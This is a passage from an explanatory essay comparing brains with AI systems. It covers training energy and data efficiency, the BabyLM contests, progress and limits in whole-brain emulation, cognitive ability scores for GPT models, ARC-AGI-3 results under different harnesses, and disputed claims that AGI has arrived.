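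Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years, so the training took as much energy as 59,000 brains use in that time.

Whether the brain is a more efficient computer than a data centre depends on how much computing the brain does. Epoch's figures imply that xAI got about 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP from each joule. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would get 110 times as many, and one at 10<sup>17</sup> would get 11,000 times as many. At 10<sup>13</sup>, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain and the data centre would be about equally efficient. In that case, the training used so much energy mainly because it involved far more arithmetic than a human life does.

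Developers only have to train a model once and can then copy it. Moravec noted this advantage in 1998, writing that each customer's copy of a speech program was "born" fully educated. If ten million people used Grok 4, each person's share of the training energy would be 31 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in two months.

A trained model may use more or less energy than a brain would for the same task. A hypothetical model might do 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, it would use about 580 joules to write a 1,000-word letter, which is about 1,300 tokens. The brain of a person who spent an hour on the letter would use 72,000 joules. But chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, and many models write long private notes before they answer. If the chips were ten times less efficient and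 the model wrote twenty times as much text, it would use 116,000 joules, more than the person's brain.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Machines compare much less favourably with the brain on learning data. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), whereas language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that current models are usually trained on trillions of words. A child who heard ten million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

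BabyLM is a competition, held since 2023, to train the best language model on about as many words as a child might hear. The main contest allows 100 million words, and a separate one allows 10 million. The third round also limited training on the same text repeatedly, so the larger models could train on no more than a billion words in total, counting repeats (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

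One of the tests pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Some of the models trained on small amounts of text did about as well on this test as a version of Llama, Meta's language model, with 70 billion adjustable connections. This suggests that a machine can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

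They did less well at understanding. Every entry scored below people on a group of tests that included judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also report a separate study in which models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at picking up what a speaker implies without saying it. The models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, which large models can do. Earlier research found that the mechanism for this develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the 100-million-word contest, no new entry beat the previous year's winner on the overall score.

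For 2026, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a BabyLM contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best score on the English grammar test by 6 May was 80.75 per cent, achieved in the 100-million-word contest, where guessing would score 50. The entry described in *Qwenfant* (2026) led the three-language contest when its makers submitted it, 11 points above their starting model. They had used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. That model was presumably trained on far more language than any child hears, and some of what it had learned may have reached the small model through its summaries. The result is therefore good evidence that cleaner text helps, but it doesn't show much about what a machine can learn from ordinary speech.

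Children learn from what they see as well as from words. By Moravec's count, one retina makes ten million detections a second, which comes to about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> by the age of four if the child's eyes are open for twelve hours a day. That is more raw signals than the trillions of words a model reads. Yet blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. Adding pictures hasn't made up for the small models' lack of words either, although the BabyLM organisers think the way they supplied the pictures may have held entrants back.

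The counts are also unfair to the models because part of a leading model's extra training text covers a wider range of subjects and languages. The model learns some law, medicine and programming, in many languages, and no child picks up all that from 100 million words. But breadth doesn't explain the whole gap, because BabyLM entrants aren't trying to teach their models law, and those models still lag behind children at following an ordinary conversation.

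### Evolution's share of the learning

Perhaps children need so little data because evolution did much of the learning for them. If so, we should count hundreds of millions of years of animal life as part of the brain's training, and xAI's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might be small by comparison.

Genes can carry only a little of the information gained through evolution, however. Moravec points out that the human genome holds a few billion binary digits. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so the genome is more than 10,000 times too small to store even one digit for each. It can supply the brain's general layout and learning rules, but a child still has to learn words such as "spoon" from other people.

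A short rule can still help a great deal if it lets a child learn from ten examples instead of ten thousand. AI developers also build on earlier work, because they choose a network's design and training method after years of experiments. Comparing thirty years of one brain with one final training run leaves out the search for a learning method on both sides, and evolution's search was far longer. The comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much computing a learner needs once it has a good method, but not how much it takes to find one.

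### Fast enough chips without the right program

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. By his own measure he was about right, since Carlsmith found that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. But this hardware alone has not produced a human-level machine.

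Part of the explanation is that a machine needs memory as well as speed. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its connections, so he had to recompute the simulated anatomy at every step. Companies can buy more memory, but they can't buy a program that learns as a child does. In BabyLM's two main contests, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between the amount of computing used and the score. With the amount of text fixed, new network designs and training methods helped more.

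Unless the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thought likely, the remaining gap has more to do with how machines learn than with how fast they calculate. Developers have partly made up for inefficient learning by using more data, which works for English prose or computer code because people have already written so much of it. This is harder for the routines of one hospital ward, because the staff have never written most of them down. A new nurse can learn them from colleagues in a few weeks.

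## How close researchers are to copying a brain

Nobody has written a program that learns language from as few words as a child does. Researchers might get such a program by copying a brain part by part, even without understanding how it works. Turing saw little point in imitating nerves, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took brain copying seriously enough to write a roadmap for it, *Whole Brain Emulation*. According to IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), the goal could apparently "be achieved by extrapolations of current technology".

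*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The report follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the holiday if the person did, and not otherwise.

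### Recording, mapping and modelling

The work has three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They may insert electrodes, or they may alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film the neurons through a microscope. The recordings help them set up a model and later test it.

Researchers then map the brain's connectome, meaning its neurons and the connections between them, which they can do only after the animal has died. They preserve the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

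Finally, programmers write equations for each neuron, connect them according to the map and adjust them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. A fair test compares the model with recordings that the programmers didn't use to adjust it. The model also needs a body, real or virtual, because researchers can't observe how it would behave if it has nothing to sense or move.

### How much detail to copy

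A model could include only the moments when neurons fire, or go down to the chemistry inside each cell. Copying finer detail requires less understanding of what the brain is doing, but far more computing. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the roadmap gave these estimates for running a human brain at three levels:

| Level | What the model follows | Computing needed (FLOP/s) | Earliest year for a supercomputer |
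|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron as well | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 |

The first date was a little early, since the American supercomputer Frontier reached 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the standard test in 2022. A thousand H100 chips could supply the arithmetic for the first level, ten million for the second and ten billion for the third. Even the first level needs 1,000 times the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's performance without copying it.

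Nobody knows which level is enough. The answer changes the computing bill by a factor of ten million, and only experiments can settle it.

### From worm to human

Progress depends heavily on the size of the animal, as figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for several worms | About half |
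| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, proofreading under way | About 80 per cent |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 in the brain | Complete | Much of the brain, but without separating every cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | About 100 |

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine pieces of five different worms.

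Software did most of the tracing for the fruit fly brain map published in 2024, and proofreading took 33 person-years. An earlier team needed 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, the map's 139,000 neurons would have taken one person almost 800 working years. A newer map covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and body as our spinal cord does.

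In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive. Researchers need both wiring and activity data to learn how structure determines activity, but they rarely have both from one animal. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

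The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, and the original release included 104 proofread cells. The images filled 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about 1.4 million times larger, so photographing all of it would produce about two zettabytes of data. That is an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, though compression could shrink the images as much as 128-fold.

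In large brains, recording neurons' activity is harder than imaging their structure. Researchers can image a preserved brain for years, but a living one scatters light, so a microscope can't pick out single cells more than about a millimetre below the surface. Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at once with a fine probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably remain impossible. Anyone copying a person would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their shape, chemistry and connections.

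### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists what is missing, including how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors pick them up.

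Some signals don't travel along the mapped connections. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they don't touch. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and models of the worm generally leave them out.

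A map of a dead brain also doesn't contain the rules by which experience changes its connections. A copy without those rules might remember an old address but could never learn a new one. Individual differences matter too, because even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

The worm is the best test of how much all this matters, because researchers have had a map of its wiring for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the muscles, but the body sends no sensory signals back to them. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added this feedback. It uses detailed models of 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. It doesn't yet include the worm's other neurons or behaviours such as learning to avoid a harmful smell.

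Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology of each cell. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for about 14 seconds. The team estimated that they would need 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms, to reach two minutes.

### What the fly model predicted

Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fly. Their 2024 model covers more than 127,000 neurons, which it treats as simple and identical apart from their connections. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level, and it fires when incoming signals push the voltage over a threshold. When neuron *j* fires, it eventually moves the voltage of neuron *i* by roughly:

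W × s<sub>j</sub> × n<sub>ij</sub>

Here n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* on the map. The sign s<sub>j</sub> is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of one synapse. Suppose W is 0.25 millivolts and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest. A signal through 20 excitatory synapses then raises the voltage by 5 millivolts, which is too little to make the neuron fire, and the increase fades unless another signal arrives soon.

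W, the only number the team fitted, has the same value throughout the brain. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map, predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and earlier measurements.

The team then stimulated other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, including some in which they had switched particular neurons on or off. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding.

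This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the team mainly tested two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't cover everything a fly does. The simulated neurons stay silent until stimulated, and the model leaves out electrical junctions, slow chemical signals and the body. Flies may also be unusually easy to model this way. Mineault points out that their brains are much alike from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex.

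### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had gone further and connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026) reports that the company called this the first brain upload to show several behaviours. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report on the field, is Eon's senior scientist. NTV's *Bilim insanları bir sinek beynini gerçekten bilgisayara yükledi mi?* (2026) explains that Eon combined his 2024 brain model with an existing virtual fly body and research on how body parts coordinate. A physics program calculates what the body touches and sees, the brain model receives this as sensory input, and its output moves the body.

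When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had published code for the brain model but had not released the new link to the body. Libero's *Il cervello di un moscerino “trasferito” su un chip* objected that no peer-reviewed paper showed that the behaviour came from the connectome alone. This gap is serious because the 2024 map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so some other program had to help turn the brain's output into steps. A walking program can make a virtual fly look lifelike even if the copied brain does little more than choose when to start and turn. Several news reports also gave the brain model's accuracy as 95 per cent, but the figure in the report that Shiu co-wrote was 91 per cent.

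The newer map of the male fly does include the nerve cord, and programmers were soon posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on a single song and made little use of visual input. In others, a trained program produced the behaviour and the fly's wiring was almost irrelevant. He regards running a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

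### Simulations the size of a human brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which built detailed models of rat cortex. In 2009 he said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". He scorned a rival simulation by Dharmendra Modha at IBM, which had about as many neurons as a cat's brain, saying its neurons were far too simple. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, the journalist John Horgan replied that neither man's simulation had senses or movement, and that both produced activity like a sleeping brain's or a brain's during a seizure.

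The European Union nevertheless backed Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project then changed its leadership and moved away from simulating a whole brain. It didn't build a human brain, but it produced useful results: detailed brain atlases, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-inspired chips, and models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery.

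In 2024, Blue Brain researchers described a model of 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. They had no complete wiring map, so they placed model neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements. This gives one possible piece of rat cortex, but not the wiring of any particular rat. Different settings can also produce the same overall activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right.

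Other groups have reached human scale by using much simpler neurons. A Japanese team used 82,944 computers to simulate a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. This part of the brain helps coordinate movement, and the model reproduced activity behind an eye-movement reflex, but it ran 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so an eight-hour working day would take 22 to 40 days to simulate.

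Lu and colleagues set their model's connections using brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres wide. Each cube contains a huge number of neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect. Each neuron in the model's cortex has about 1,000 incoming synapses on average, compared with nearer 10,000 in a real one. After the team adjusted the model to match scans of a person looking at pictures, its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans. But the memories and skills that distinguish one person from another depend on details far smaller than the cubes, so the model can't contain them.

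Memory now limits simulations at mouse scale more than computing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models of 70 million neurons need about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply. The models also need one to two terabytes of memory, but a leading chip holds 288 gigabytes, so they would have to run across four to eight chips that exchange signals quickly. By the same calculation, a model of a human brain would need thousands of chips.

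### What a full map would cost

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons could cost more because they are larger and more tangled. A skilled proofreader may need 40 hours to correct the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron.

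AI is making proofreading cheaper. A system called PATHFINDER, reported in 2025, reportedly let proofreaders get through 84 times as much work on high-quality images. If proofreading makes up 95 per cent of the cost and becomes 84 times cheaper, the total falls by about 94 per cent, to roughly $430 million for a mouse and $530 billion for a human. Most of the rest would go on preparing and photographing the tissue. By one estimate, photographing a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Faster methods that swell the tissue and photograph it with ordinary light may reduce that number, but nobody has tried them at anything like this scale.

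Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly announcement, or by early 2028. That looks very unlikely if Eon intends to copy a real mouse, because one large American project has allowed five years just to photograph ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain.

### Whether copying could come first

A faithful emulation of a healthy adult's brain would be human-level by almost any definition, and researchers could build it without a theory of intelligence. But they haven't yet emulated even a worm well enough to reproduce everything it does. To emulate a human, they would have to find out which details matter in small animals, learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then map a brain more than 600,000 times the size of a fly's. A human emulation before the middle of the century would be surprising unless AI systems do much of the research, and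 AI that could do that might already be close to human level.

Slow progress in brain emulation is weak evidence that human-level AI is far away, because the companies that train language models aren't trying to copy brains. Brain research could still help human-level AI arrive sooner if neuroscientists discovered how children learn from so little data, and they might need only part of a brain to do that. The fly model can't help with this because its connections never change.

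## How AI systems score on tests of human mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, ten out of ten for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. This is partly because a large language model's connections normally stay fixed after training. The simulated fly brain's connections are fixed too. Comparing the computing power of chips and brains could not have revealed this gap in GPT-5's abilities.

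### What GPT-5 could and couldn't do

Many of the tasks look easy. In one, the system must say which letter is missing from "do_r". In another, it must judge whether a shopper carrying a can of Pringles to the till is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

| Ability (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
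|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Finding rules from examples or feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, and most tasks with images or video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some tests of fluency |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Rotating shapes, mazes, half of perception |
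| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, telling speech sounds apart |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and sums |

One of the lost reasoning points was for adaptation, which psychologists measure in people with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person sorts cards without knowing whether to go by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and changes the rule without warning.

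The retrieval tasks include a question about how Napoleon won his South African campaign. To answer well, a system must point out that he never fought one. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. The storage tasks require the system to remember something from an earlier day, such as the name of a woman the user introduced yesterday or a new balance-sheet standard that colleagues discussed this week.

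The total is harder to interpret than the separate marks. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that weighting the ten areas equally is a choice, and a score of 100 requires mastery of all ten, which many people with degrees don't have. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress, object that existing tests of this kind lack robust comparisons with people. Without those, we can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95 or 75. The marks are also old, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

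### Averages that hide a weakness

A plain average lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires enough of every ability, so a very weak one should pull the total down sharply. He replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10]<sup>1/p</sup>

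Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub> are the percentage scores for the ten abilities, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values give the weakest abilities more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1.

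Fourati's final score is the mean of these results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58 per cent at p = 1 (one point above the published total), 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 and almost zero at p = −0.5 or below. Its final score is 24 per cent, and GPT-4's is 7.

The measure is very sensitive to a zero. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent instead of zero for storing memories. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the score by his formula more than doubles, to about 55 per cent. A system that scored zero for memory storage and 100 per cent for everything else would have an ordinary average of 90 per cent but would score under 40 per cent by his formula.

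Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to the score of GPT-5's best version on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles of which it solved about 18 per cent. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores measure different things. The penalty for a missing ability should depend on how well a system can work around it. A person with severe amnesia can't hold most jobs, but someone with a poor memory and a good notebook often can. Neither 57 nor 24 per cent measures how much work remains before someone builds AGI.

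### Comparing machines with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each system directly with people. Their list of ten abilities, which they call faculties, overlaps with the other list but also includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Two of the ten, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

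Testers would first give a system many different tasks for each faculty. They would use private questions so that its developers couldn't have trained it on the answers, and an independent group would check the tasks and results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The testers would then calculate the percentage of adults the system beat on each faculty.

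This would produce a profile instead of a single total. A system might beat 99 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with at least some real tasks. A system that beat the median adult on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings, and it would be more rounded than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it is still a minority.

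In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three imaginary systems. They could not have drawn full profiles of real ones, because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public. So we can't yet use the framework to compare any existing system with adults. The shortage of learning tests is a particular problem because learning is where critics most expect machines to fall short.

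### Puzzles that test learning

The longest-running attempt to test learning is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and factual knowledge doesn't help.

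Language models that answered immediately did badly on the first ARC-AGI test, however much text they were trained on. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, introduced in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90 per cent on both versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

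ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. Each game has a series of levels that combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as a key or a flower.

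Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The Foundation says in this sense that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person might not finish all of them.

Players who learn from fewer moves score higher. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25 per cent for that level. If it needed 100, it gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves does not count as an action. Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. An AI that matched the human on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it had used twice as many actions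 as the human on each of those levels, it would score 10 per cent.

A low score doesn't mean that a system solved few games. A system that finished every game but took three and a half times as many actions as a person would score about 8 per cent, so GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent doesn't necessarily mean, as Alberto thought, that it solved fewer than one game in ten.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation originally compared models with the second-best of the ten people. In its April revision it switched to a more ordinary player, which raised Opus 4.6's score to 0.50 per cent.

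### The same model with and without its earlier thoughts

Six months later GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, depending on the harness.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | By July | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
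| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gap comes from how much of its reasoning the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game and any notes it wrote for itself, but the harness discards the private reasoning that led to its last move. A person in that position would forget every thought after each turn and have to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter, the harness behind the 99.9 per cent, passes the reasoning on to the next turn. When the record gets too long, it also uses compaction to condense the older parts.

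OpenAI had complained about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company described one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI ran that test itself, but Chollet largely accepted its case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses built to beat the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers state the settings and the cost.

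The 62.7 per cent score is the like-for-like figure for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness treats every model alike. It is more than double the 30.2 per cent that Claude Opus 5 had scored in July. The 99.9 per cent score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard score also seems to depend heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself. Astra's results with that harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, whereas it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting with the Provider Adapter.

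ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result that surprised the benchmark's designers, who had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people, even in games the machines could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. In its notes, it invented a kind of algebra to record where objects were and which moves to make next.

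However, Astra cost much more than a person. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

Researchers still disagree about what makes the games hard for other systems. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that the main obstacle is perception, because the model receives each picture as a grid of numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation had rejected this explanation in April, after Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a specially designed harness. Perception clearly didn't stop Astra, but it may still limit the much smaller programs in the Foundation's public competition, which have to run on a single chip without an internet connection.

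### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Both also stood to gain if people believed them, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

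Huang's statement is also weak evidence because he had made the same claim before. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had both recently said AGI was already here. The best models were then scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If Huang would have repeated the claim in September with or without Astra's results, we can learn little about those results from it.

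ARC Prize had just measured those results, but it declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra has done this for one family of games, in which the same move always has the same effect and each level has a fixed goal. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but said the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

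The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks. He had published them at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as the terms of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general ability. The tasks include:

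- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, though its small grids are simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI has offered some evidence on the mathematical task by using Astra to check a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. But the task calls for proofs from anywhere in the mathematical literature, and other mathematicians still have to examine this one. The list is also an uneven test of human-level ability, because most adults could follow the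 film but hardly any could write the book.

A more capable model that OpenAI had not released produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society uses this case to point out that if one model finds proofs, another plays games and a third drives a car, the industry has shown all three abilities, but no single system has shown that generality.

The Society, which runs a journal and a conference on AGI, also compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. Some are practical, such as going into a strange house and making coffee, or enrolling at a university and earning a degree. Others require a machine to pass for a person in conversation or do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra did well on some modern benchmarks, scoring 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and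 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. For several of the older tests, nobody had tested Astra directly. For the conversation test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

The public evidence doesn't support Brockman and Huang on any of the stricter definitions, but it doesn't refute them on every definition. Astra has reached human level by the standard of learning an unfamiliar game from few moves.

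### Learning that lasts beyond one conversation

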